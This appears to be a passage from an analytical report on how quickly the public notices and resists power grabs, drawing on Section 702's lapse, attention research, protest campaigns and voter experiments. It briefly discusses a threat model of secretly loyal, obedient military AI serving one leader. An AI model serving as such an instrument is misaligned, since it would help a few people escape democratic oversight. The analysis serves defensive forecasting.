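Section 702 also has expiry dates, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. During the 2024 debate, a proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. In April 2026, a group of lawmakers from both parties insisted on a warrant requirement, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, as Guariglia recounts in *Keep Pushing* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns for the requirement. More short extensions followed. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against an extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, as Roll Call reported in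 *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

Collection continued anyway because a secret court had approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, and such approvals stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The current approvals appear to last until 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Senate committee chairs have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

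Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the newly elected Congress meets in January. One Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act now because he expects the next Congress to pass a "very different" version. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, says he has never felt so close to winning them, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

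Surveillance powers have probably not been a mainstream topic in the United States since the Snowden disclosures, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. A power that expires unless legislators renew it gives organised opponents another chance to oppose it every few years, whether or not the public is watching. A permanent power gives them no such chance, so an analyst should find out early which kind a suspected power grab would use.

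### Are attention spans getting shorter?

The Snowden measurements date from 2013, and online attention may move faster now. *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. It found similar acceleration in other data, including cinema ticket sales and a century of phrases in books. Topics rose and fell more steeply but did not reach higher peaks.

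They explained this with a model in which people imitate each other's interest in a topic, tire of it as it ages, and have limited attention to divide among competing topics. When they raised only the rate at which people produce and consume content, the model reproduced the faster rises and falls without any change in individuals' ability to concentrate.

The fall in how long a hashtag stays popular, from 17.5 to 11.9 hours, is 32 percent. The same drop would cut a four-week window to less than three weeks, but it's doubtful whether the figure applies to scandals, which last for weeks rather than hours. The study also found no clear acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or in citations of scientific papers, where people are looking for knowledge more than novelty. Reading about a surveillance programme seems closer to those activities than to following a hashtag.

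How a story spreads may affect how long attention lasts more than the year it breaks. *Evaluating the Effect of Viral Posts on Social Media Engagement* (Sangiorgio et al., 2025) covers more than 1,000 European news outlets on Facebook and YouTube from 2018 to 2023. Most viral posts brought no lasting growth in engagement. Where engagement did grow, quick gains faded faster than slow ones. So a leak that spreads widely in one day may leave organisers less time than an investigation that builds over several weeks.

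### Acting when nobody is watching

Governments can also time their actions for when public attention is elsewhere. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, compared the dates of Israeli military attacks between 2000 and 2011 with the content of US evening news. Attacks were more likely on the day before a predictable event, such as a major sports or political one, filled the news. The most affecting coverage, with pictures and stories of the victims, tends to appear a day after an attack, when it would have to compete with the event. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and could be postponed. The researchers found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

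Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, similarly found that US presidents tended to sign executive orders just before days when other stories dominated the news. They did so mainly when the opposing party controlled Congress, and with orders likely to attract bad publicity.

A busy news day doesn't necessarily hide a government's action for long. On 13 July 1994, the day Italy played in the football World Cup semi-final, Silvio Berlusconi's government issued a decree that would keep many corruption suspects out of jail. The match may have reduced the first day's coverage, but prosecutors and the public objected so strongly that the government withdrew the decree about a week later.

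In most cases, then, timing an act to coincide with a distraction probably delays the public's response by days rather than weeks. A few days can decide a coup, but distraction matters less in a gradual takeover unless it comes from a war or another crisis that can fill the news for months.

### Choosing an attention window

The window of public attention is best counted from the day documents or other strong proof appear. For the general public, the central estimate is four weeks, with a low case of one week and a high case of ten. The low case matches searches for PRISM. The high case is ten weeks because, by the 11th week, searches for all the terms Preibusch followed were at most 0.02 percentage points above the baseline.

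The estimate should be closer to ten weeks if most people can see the harm in their own lives and it continues, and closer to one week if the harm falls on a few people or a larger story is about to break. Continued press coverage does not justify a longer estimate. A new disclosure can start another period of attention, but probably a weaker one if it only adds detail. Searches for "NSA" rose again in late 2013, by no more than 0.06 percentage points.

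The analyst then compares the window with the time organisers need. If the one-week case has a 25 percent chance, the four-week case 50 percent and the ten-week case 25 percent, organisers who can bring out a large crowd in three weeks have a 75 percent chance of being in time. Organisers who need eight weeks have a 25 percent chance. Three separate disclosures would raise that 25 percent to 58 percent if each gave them an independent 25 percent chance, but this is too optimistic if the public is already tired of the subject.

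Courts, companies and organised groups can keep acting after public attention fades, so they need a separate estimate. It can be based on the next date that forces a decision, such as an election, a court hearing or the expiry of a law. If there is no such date, two years from disclosure is a reasonable first guess, though it rests mainly on the Snowden case and assumes that courts and legislatures still work. If the threat would become entrenched 12 months after disclosure, this slower response will probably come too late, and the public's chance of stopping the threat will depend on how many people act in the first few weeks.

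## Judging whether an abstract threat will move people

A plot to build secretly loyal AI would have no victims anyone could photograph, and it might do no visible harm for years. Two well-known ideas from psychology have done badly in recent large tests: that people think vaguely about distant things, and that they care more about one named person than about a statistic. These ideas suggest that the public would respond weakly even after it found out about the plot, but it is probably more useful to ask whether people believe they can stop it and whether they have something specific to do about it by a certain date.

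### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far away a thing feels from oneself, here and now. Trope and Liberman (2010) distinguish four kinds in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*: distance in time, distance in space, social distance (how unlike oneself the people involved are) and hypotheticality (how unlikely the thing is). According to their theory, the further away a thing feels, the more abstractly people think about it. Someone invited to a wedding a year away thinks about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before the wedding they think about what to wear and how to get there. To most people, an AI-enabled power grab probably feels far off in time and unlikely.

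Abstract thinking can help people act on their core values, as Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) point out in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, so the theory does not imply that people ignore whatever is distant. To conclude that a remote threat will leave the public passive, an analyst has to assume both that distance makes people think abstractly and that abstract thinking makes them less likely to act.

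*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first assumption with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. Participants imagined everyday actions as either near or distant in one of the four senses. For each action, they chose between a description of how people do it and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, can be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. The theory predicts that people will choose the "why" description more often when the action is distant.

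The table gives the effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive d supports the theory. The tests of time and space repeated well-known experiments, while the other two extended the same method.

| Kind of distance | Original effect | Effect in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | – | −0.27 |
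| Likelihood | – | 0.03 |

Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. Participants who imagined the distant future chose the abstract description for 9.4 of 19 actions on average, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined the near future. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, apparently because of the wording. The abstract descriptions were often more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions more often for someone close to them. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

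Defenders of the theory attribute the results to flaws in the test. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, objects that many participants were inattentive or not reading in their native language, and that some translations and instructions were poor. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time made people think more abstractly. Inattention is unlikely to explain much, since the results hardly changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17 percent of participants who failed a comprehension check. Poor translation is harder to rule out, although the effects did not differ noticeably between languages.

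*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, used more than one method. It repeated 20 published studies sampled from the theory's literature, with 6,513 participants in all, and 19 failed to replicate. Distance in time may still have a small effect on how people think, but an analyst should not lower the estimated chance of a public response just because a threat is abstract.

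### One victim or many

Campaigners often look for one person whose story illustrates a larger harm. The classic evidence for doing so comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

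Teaching people about this inconsistency made them less generous. When participants read before giving that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, and gifts to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26.

People give more help to a specific recipient even when they don't know who it is, according to earlier work that Small and colleagues describe. They gave more towards a house for a needy family if the charity had already selected the family than if it was about to, although they weren't told which family it was. In another experiment, people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished that person more harshly. If this holds in politics, a campaign against a power grab could benefit from being able to name the official behind it.

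In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that people gave more money to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one, but that identifying the members of a group of eight did little to increase donations. A campaign on behalf of thousands of victims might therefore gain little from naming them all.

Later work casts doubt on the effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that size, in about 53 of 100 pairs, the person who sees an identified victim will be more generous than the person who sees statistics. The effect was most reliable when the victim was a photographed child living in poverty. A later reanalysis of the same studies, which adjusted for journals' preference for positive results, put the correlation at 0.002.

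Direct repetitions have also failed. Maier and colleagues (2024) found no effect when they repeated Small and colleagues' experiment, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat it. When researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, the number of victims and the details about them made no difference to how much people said they would give.

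All these experiments measured small gifts of money, so they don't show whether a victim's story can start a protest. Iranians did protest in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, but they already knew what those police did, and the news of her death gave them an occasion to protest together. A named victim may prompt people who already object to act, but analysts should not assume that a sympathetic victim will create new opponents.

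### Climate change as a test

Climate change is the best-studied threat whose harms are spread across many people and many years. Spence and colleagues interviewed 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010. People were more worried about climate change and more willing to cut their energy use if they thought it was certain, would come soon, and would affect their own area and people like themselves.

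But many interviewees did not see it as distant. Forty-one percent said Britain was already feeling the effects, and 53 percent expected it to affect their local area. Those who thought it would mostly harm developing countries were more prepared to act.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found the same in other countries, and argued in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that distance had little to do with inaction. In the 27 opinion polls they reviewed, most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. In the United States, almost half of respondents already thought so in 1997, according to *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), a UNSW article by the psychologist Ben Newell. The three researchers also reviewed 30 experiments and found little sign that making climate change feel closer led people to do more about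 it.

*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys and experiments separately. In 40 surveys and similar studies, people who saw climate change as more distant did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. In 34 experiments that tried to reduce the distance, the average effect on action was only 0.03, though those that targeted several kinds of distance at once had somewhat larger effects. The surveys and experiments can both be right, probably because people who already care about the climate both notice its effects and change their behaviour, so a message that changes only how near climate change seems has little effect on what they do.

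The largest single experiment produced a similar result. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance, which means making the threat feel closer, strengthened people's beliefs about climate change the most, by 2.3 percent. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites the same experiment as evidence that making the threat feel closer is still a promising way to promote action. Doing so did change beliefs, but a forecast of public resistance depends on what people will make an effort to do.

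People have heard about climate change for decades, so they may well see an AI-enabled power grab as more remote. But as with climate change, a campaign that only persuades them the danger is near will probably get more agreement than action.

### Resignation

Newell suggests that campaigners instead strengthen people's belief that they can act and that their actions will work. People who lack this belief may do nothing about a threat even if they consider it real and close.

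In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use "digital resignation" to describe how people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but believe they can't. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58 percent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. People who knew more about how marketers used their data were more likely to be resigned.

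Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling. For example, privacy policies are long and full of jargon, and their name misleads many people into thinking that a site with one will not share their data. People who try to take control of their data and fail learn to stop trying.

Governments seem to produce the same feeling. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 79 percent of Americans felt they had little or no control over what the government did with their data, and 61 percent doubted that anything they did to protect their privacy online would make much difference. This could help explain why disapproval of the NSA's programmes outlasted public interest in them.

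Resigned people think a campaign will fail no matter who joins it, while free riders think it is worthwhile but leave it to others. Suppose 70 percent of a country opposes a measure, but six in ten of those opponents think nothing can stop it. That leaves only 28 percent of the public for a campaign to recruit, and some of them may free ride.

The evidence for the resignation account comes mostly from surveys, so it has the same weakness as the early work on distance. People who never meant to act may excuse themselves by saying that action is useless. But the two accounts imply different remedies. If distance is the obstacle, more information about the threat should help, whereas resigned people need a reason to think they can win. An analyst can look for polls that ask both whether people object and whether they think protest would work.

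### Three campaigns against abstract threats

Many people have acted against measures at least as technical as a rule about military AI. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the Protect IP Act (PIPA), would have let US courts order companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Opponents said this would lead to censorship and damage the system of internet addresses. On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours, and thousands of other sites joined the protest.

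More than 8 million people used Wikipedia's page to look up their representatives, and 7 million signed a petition on Google's home page. The news organisation ProPublica counted 31 members of Congress against the bills before the blackout and 101 the day after. On 20 January, four days before a scheduled Senate vote, congressional leaders shelved both bills.

The protest in Europe was against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks. Negotiators had published an official draft in April 2010, but mass protests began only in January 2012, when Poland announced it was about to sign. The EU and 22 of its member states signed on 26 January. On 11 February tens of thousands of people marched in cities across Europe, and about 2.8 million signed a petition. The European Parliament rejected the treaty on 4 July by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

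In Britain, Keir Starmer's government announced on 26 September 2025 that people would need a digital identity to prove their right to work. A petition against it on Parliament's website passed a million signatures within about a day and eventually had more than 2.8 million, equal to about 4 percent of the population. In January 2026 the government said that workers could use other documents instead, which made the digital identity optional, but it kept the scheme.

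| Campaign | Measure made public | First large-scale action | Mobilisation lag | Result | Reversal lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA | October 2011 | Website blackout, January 2012 | 12 weeks | Shelved, January 2012 | 2 days |
| ACTA | April 2010 | Street protests, January 2012 | 21 months | Rejected, July 2012 | About 5 months |
| Digital identity | September 2025 | Mass petition, September 2025 | About 1 day | Made optional, January 2026 | About 3½ months |

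These times are not quite comparable, because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching in February. The campaigns also had help. The White House had criticised the approach taken in SOPA and PIPA days before the blackout, and the bills threatened the business of some of the richest American companies. In Britain, the pollster More in Common found that support for digital identity had fallen from 53 percent in June to 31 percent just after the announcement. That fall gave nervous MPs their own reason to object.

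Britons had approved of digital identity as a general idea, but many changed their minds when a government they disliked proposed a particular version. A poll taken before a threat has a definite form may therefore be a poor guide to later opposition.

### What the campaigns had in common

Each campaign opposed a named measure, so millions of people could ask for the same thing. People could start with something that took a few minutes, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. Each campaign also had someone to organise it, though the British petition needed little more than one person and a government website.

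Two of the three campaigns had a deadline within weeks. ACTA is the best evidence that this matters, because the draft was public for 21 months before the protests and its contents were no less abstract in January 2012. By then, however, governments were about to sign it, and Americans had just defeated a similar measure, which would have given people less reason to resign themselves to it. British campaigners managed without a close deadline, since the government planned to introduce the scheme by 2029, but they could build on an old argument over national identity cards, which Parliament had created in 2006 and abolished four years later.

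It also helped that members of Congress could vote against SOPA and the European Parliament could reject ACTA, and that both had to face voters again. After a successful power grab, a legislature might no longer have the power to refuse.

Some of the groups behind the SOPA protest tried a similar method against mass surveillance on 11 February 2014, in a campaign called The Day We Fight Back. Thousands of websites carried a banner and Americans made tens of thousands of calls to Congress, but the protest had little visible effect. The surveillance was already under way, no decisive vote was near, and the largest sites did not black out their pages.

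A campaign with a named measure, a deadline and an easy first step can still lose. In March 2019, with Britain due to leave the European Union within days, more than 6 million people signed a petition to cancel its departure. The government refused, and Britain left the following January. These features can therefore shorten the mobilisation lag without making reversal likely, especially when the government's position has strong supporters.

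### Data centres and political power

AI has now produced a large public reaction, mostly against data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Data centres are visible, which may help explain why voters opposed them, but opponents also had a named proposal, a fixed polling day, local organisers and a secret ballot that let people object with little effort or risk. The votes cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. They are also weak evidence of how the same voters would react to a power grab, since a person can object to a higher electricity bill without any view on who should command military AI.

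In August 2025, 77 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that people might use AI to stir up political chaos. But they were probably thinking more of fake videos than of an army of obedient machines, and pollsters have seldom asked directly about AI-enabled power grabs. In a Pew survey that June, about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives and nearly as many felt they had little or none, which suggests resignation more than indifference.

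Public action over AI and political power has been much rarer than action over data centres, but it can be fast. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on 27 February. The next day, about four times as many Americans deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT app as had the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Within days OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

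This reaction had the same features as the three campaigns: a particular contract, a deadline that the department had set for Anthropic, and a form of protest that took a few seconds. Customers also had another product to switch to. However, OpenAI changed only the wording of the agreement, and it had its own reasons to do so, including criticism from its staff. The episode is evidence that people can react quickly to a dispute about AI and state power, but not that they can stop a determined government.

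### Estimating the response

An analyst can start by asking whether the threat has a name, a decision deadline, an organiser and an easy first action for people to take. If it has all four, a mobilisation lag of between one day and twelve weeks is a reasonable first guess for petitions, calls and boycotts. Strikes and mass marches need a longer estimate because taking part is harder. If there is no deadline, the 21 months that passed before the ACTA protests are a better guide.

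The chance that people act at all is harder to estimate, because nobody keeps a list of the campaigns that never grew. Defensible starting points are one in two for a threat with all four features and one in ten for a threat with none, though these figures rest more on judgement than data. The estimate should be higher if a similar campaign has recently won, and lower if polls show that most opponents think resistance is useless.

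People planning a power grab can try to avoid creating such a target. A president who wants military AI that is personally loyal could spread the change over dozens of contracts and technical standards, none of which needs a vote. Opponents can create the target themselves. For example, a legislator could introduce a bill to ban military AI that obeys one person. The bill would give the issue a name, and once a vote was scheduled, organisers could ask the public to act before it.

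## Judging whether people will oppose their own side

A democratic violation is an act that breaks a basic rule of democracy, such as fair elections or free speech. When a leader commits one, supporters have to choose between the rule and a leader they otherwise like. In surveys of this choice, few Americans would vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate committed one violation, but most would vote to remove a governor of their own party who committed six. If the violations come three months apart, a majority takes at least six months longer to support removal when the governor starts with the mildest than when the governor starts with the worst.

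Whether people will oppose their own side matters to a forecast because a leader's opponents may object to almost anything the leader does. A campaign that wants to grow beyond them has to win over some of the leader's supporters.

### How voters weigh policy against democracy

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, describe the choice with a simple model. Voter i gives candidate j the score

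u = −Σₖ αₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − δMⱼ

Here xᵢₖ is the voter's favourite position on issue k, xⱼₖ is the candidate's position, and αₖ is how much the issue matters to the voter. Mⱼ is 1 if the candidate has committed a violation and 0 otherwise, and δ is the penalty for it. The voter chooses the candidate with the higher score. In the model, everyone dislikes violations, so nobody supports a candidate because of one.

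Suppose candidates compete on a single issue, measured from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. Candidate A stands at 6 and candidate B at 4. If both respect the rules, A wins everyone above 5. If A then commits a violation, a voter at 5.5 scores A at −4.25 and B at −2.25, and switches to B. A voter at 7 scores A at −5 and B at −9, and stays with A. The boundary between A's voters and B's moves from 5 to 6. If voters are spread evenly across the scale, A loses 10 percent of the electorate.

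Now move A to 8 and B to 2. The same violation shifts the boundary only to 5.33, so A loses 3.3 percent. The voter at 5.5 stays with A this time, because B's policies have become so unattractive. In general the boundary moves by

δ / (2α(x_A − x_B))

The shift is smaller when the candidates are further apart or when voters care more about the issue. It is also smaller when voters are more polarised, because fewer of them are near the boundary. The penalty is still 4 in all these cases, so a country can become worse at punishing violations without anyone caring less about democracy.

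### What one violation costs a candidate

Graham and Svolik tested the model in August and September 2018 with a candidate-choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits the researchers assign at random. Each of 1,691 Americans made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. They read each candidate's age, profession, party and policies, among other things. In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

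A violation reduced a candidate's average vote share from 50.0 to 38.3 percent. The loss reported in the paper as 11.7 percent is actually 11.7 percentage points, or about 23 percent of the candidate's voters.

Many of these match-ups were unlike real elections because the computer assigned policies without regard to party. Graham and Svolik therefore looked separately at contests between a Democrat and a Republican in which the Republican was to the right on both issues. In those contests, the loss was only 3.5 points.

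Their best-known figure, that 13.1 percent of voters would desert their own party over a violation, is in a different unit because it is a relative decline. In contests between the parties, 63.05 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates respected the rules, and 54.76 percent did when their own candidate broke them. That drop of 8.3 points is 13.1 percent of 63.05.

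Suppose a candidate starts with 55 percent of the vote against one rival, and 45 of those points come from members of the candidate's own party. The table is based on the assumptions that a violation reduces this candidate's support by as much as it reduced the average candidate's, and that every lost vote goes to the rival.

| Published figure | What it measures | Candidate's new share | Result |
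|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 | Percentage points, all match-ups | 43.3% | Loses |
| 3.5 | Percentage points, realistic match-ups | 51.5% | Wins |
| 13.1 | Proportion of the party's own voters | 49.1% | Narrowly loses |

Confusing percentage points with percent can reverse a forecast. A candidate who starts at 57 percent and drops 11.7 points ends with 45.3 percent and is defeated. An analyst who instead subtracted 11.7 percent of the candidate's votes would get 50.3 percent and predict a win.

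The 3.5-point loss is the best guide to an American general election. At that rate, a candidate with a lead of about 7 points can violate a democratic principle and still win. Graham and Svolik point out that only 5.1 percent of House districts were closer than that in 2016, and 15.2 percent in 2018.

Voters were also harder on the other party's candidates. Strong partisans were less than half as likely to punish their own party's candidate as people who leaned towards the opposing party. This double standard weakens primary elections as a safeguard, because in most states the people who would punish a candidate most severely cannot vote in that candidate's primary.

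### Evidence from real elections

Graham and Svolik found a similar loss in Montana. The day before a special U.S. House election in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from *The Guardian*. Officials had already received more than 90 percent of the absentee ballots, so almost all absentee voters had chosen without knowing about the assault.

The researchers compared how the two groups' votes in 87 precincts had changed since November 2016. The assault lowered Gianforte's support by about 3.6 points among people who voted on election day. The drop was largest in politically mixed precincts and very small in heavily Republican ones. Gianforte won the election by 50.2 to 44.1 percent.

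About 73 percent of Montana's voters used absentee ballots that year, so a loss of 3.6 points among the rest comes to only about one point overall. Many voters who might have objected had already voted. The case is weaker evidence of how voters respond to threats to democracy than of how they respond to a candidate's character, since people may have objected to the violence rather than to an attack on the free press.

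Malzahn and Hall (2024), in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, found that Republicans who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election ran about 3.2 points behind other Republicans in statewide races in 2022. They found no such gap in House races, perhaps because many House districts are more partisan. Election deniers may have differed from other Republicans in other ways, but estimates of the loss from three quite different methods all fall between 3 and 4 points.

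### Six violations by one governor

Elections come years apart, and vote shares do not show when people changed their minds. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, measured the timing directly. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about an invented governor of their own state who shared their party and views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor then took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a term ends.

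An earlier survey of 1,568 people had rated how much various acts would harm democracy. From mildest to worst, the six that Yeung used were:

1. Barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organisations that help run the voting.
2. Supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates.
3. Banning rallies by the opposing party's extremists in the state capital.
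4. Ruling by executive order after opposing legislators had blocked the governor's plans.
5. Signing a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party extra seats.
6. Proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission.

One group saw the acts in this order, another saw them in reverse, and a third saw them in a mixed order. A fourth group read about six controversial decisions that broke no democratic rule, such as vetoing a bill.

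When the acts grew steadily worse, 30 percent of respondents turned against the governor after the first act, and 46 percent had done so by the second. Opponents therefore became a majority no earlier than the third act, six months after the first. When the worst act came first, 52 percent turned at once. A third of the rest turned after the next act, bringing the total to about 68 percent.

By the sixth act, the order no longer made a difference. In each of the three groups that read about violations, 18 to 19 percent never voted to remove the governor. Starting with milder acts delayed majority opposition but didn't prevent it, though a delay may be enough for a power grab to succeed. If the governor becomes entrenched four months after the first act, for example, a majority will oppose him by then only if he started with the worst act rather than the mildest.

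A would-be autocrat may not need to escalate in careful steps. Governors who committed the violations in a mixed order kept their supporters about as long as those who started small. Supporters reacted clearly faster only when the worst violation came first. Yeung suggests that a severe first act alerts people to a leader's intentions and affects how they see everything the leader does afterwards.

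Yeung counted people as having turned the first time they voted to remove the governor, even if they later changed their minds, so the totals do not mean that four in five respondents wanted the governor gone at any one moment. Of those who saw no violations, 60 percent also voted for removal at some point, so the undemocratic acts added about 21 points by the end. The others who turned would probably have done so against any governor who made six unpopular decisions in a row.

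### Why the two experiments disagree

Graham and Svolik's respondents could punish a candidate only by voting for another. If the other candidate was from the opposing party, that meant voting for someone they might disagree with on almost everything. Yeung's respondents could remove the governor without choosing a successor.

A Polish experiment suggests that a rival candidate greatly affects whether voters oppose their own side. In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard*, Jacob asked voters to choose between candidates from Poland's two main political camps. Some then learned that their choice had won and had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission. They disapproved, but hardly any changed their vote for the next election. Yeung's governor was also already in office but, unlike this politician, faced no opponent.

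In late 2021 and early 2022, Americans responded similarly when they read that their own party had cheated in a fictional election. Their warmth towards the party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, but the share willing to vote for the other party rose by only about 6 percentage points. When they could also choose an independent candidate, most of those who left their party chose the independent.

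The experiments also differed in how many violations people saw. Someone who reads about one undemocratic act may reasonably wait to see whether it was a mistake, and Yeung's respondents got to see what the governor did next. But waiting cannot explain the whole difference, because 30 percent of Yeung's respondents turned against the governor after a single act, the mildest one. Graham and Svolik's comparable figure was 13.1 percent. Some of that gap may come from people who would have voted to remove a governor over any controversial decision.

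To forecast an election, the analyst should use the smaller losses found in candidate-choice experiments. Yeung's figures are a better guide to protests or calls for a leader to resign, because people can join these without supporting the other party. The figures are still too high to predict protest turnout, because answering a survey takes no effort and carries no risk.

### What the experiments leave out

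Respondents in both experiments learned about every violation immediately, in neutral words, so the results leave out the delay in noticing, which may be long. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reports a poll taken in the days after the first Snowden disclosures, when the story was front-page news. Only 48 percent of Americans were following the news about phone records very or fairly closely. If only 48 percent of a governor's supporters heard about the violations and the rest did not react, the share turning against the governor by the second violation would fall from 46 percent to 22 percent.

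*(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* reports a 2023 survey in which Tomz and Weeks had Americans read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for help winning an election. Even when the facts were not in doubt, 73 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans preferred their own party's candidate. The candidate lost fewer supporters when party leaders justified the request or cast doubt on whether it had happened, and real leaders nearly always have someone to do both.

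### What makes voters harsher or more lenient

Voters seem more willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when they can still support their party in other races on the ballot. In candidate-choice experiments published in 2026, Huang, Lovett and Helmke varied the number of races in which people could vote. The total penalty for undemocratic candidates rose from 11 percent with one race to 17.9 percent with several. If the 3.5-point loss in realistic match-ups grew in the same proportion, it would reach 5.7 points, and the candidate who started at 55 percent would fall to 49.3 percent and lose.

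That may be too hopeful. The 2022 ballots listed several races, and statewide candidates who denied the 2020 result still ran only about 3 points behind. But Huang and colleagues found support for their result in data from the same elections. An analyst could reasonably add a point or two to the expected loss when many offices are elected on the same day.

Foreign threats make people more forgiving of undemocratic candidates in their own party. In December 2023, 2,611 Americans read about an invented presidential candidate from their own party. Some read that he would bypass Congress with executive orders and restrict critical media, and others read that he would respect both. They then read about either peace or an escalating conflict with China or Russia. Those who read about a conflict still preferred the candidate who would respect Congress and the media, but by a smaller margin. Among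 Republicans the preference disappeared, and among Democrats it shrank the least. Respondents saw the undemocratic candidate as more aggressive and intimidating, and apparently found those qualities more useful during a conflict.

A leader who wants personal control over military AI systems could present that control as a response to a rival power. If so, the analyst should lower the estimated share of supporters who will turn against the leader, especially if the rival poses a real threat.

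The kind of violation also makes some difference. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, the position that lost a candidate the most support was wanting to prosecute journalists, at 16.1 points, followed by ignoring court rulings, at 14.1. Candidates lost 10.5 points for ruling by executive order and 10.2 for banning protests. Voters punished extramarital affairs and tax offences more severely than any of these.

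Another comparison suggests that people may react more to how politicians argue than to what they do to elections. *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy* (2026), a preprint from August, describes a survey experiment with 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy. Participants disapproved more of breaches of deliberative norms, the standards for public debate, than of threats to core electoral institutions. People with populist attitudes were more tolerant than others of threats to elections, and less tolerant of breaches in debate. Disapproval is easier to express than a change of vote, but the result suggests that a leader who quietly rewrites the election rules may provoke less anger than one who insults opponents on television, even if the first is more dangerous.

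Americans also disagree about what counts as a violation. The University of Rochester reported that Democrats and Republicans differed sharply over voting-access laws in an earlier candidate-choice experiment by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. One party may therefore see a legal change to voting rules as an attack on democracy while the other sees it as a defence.

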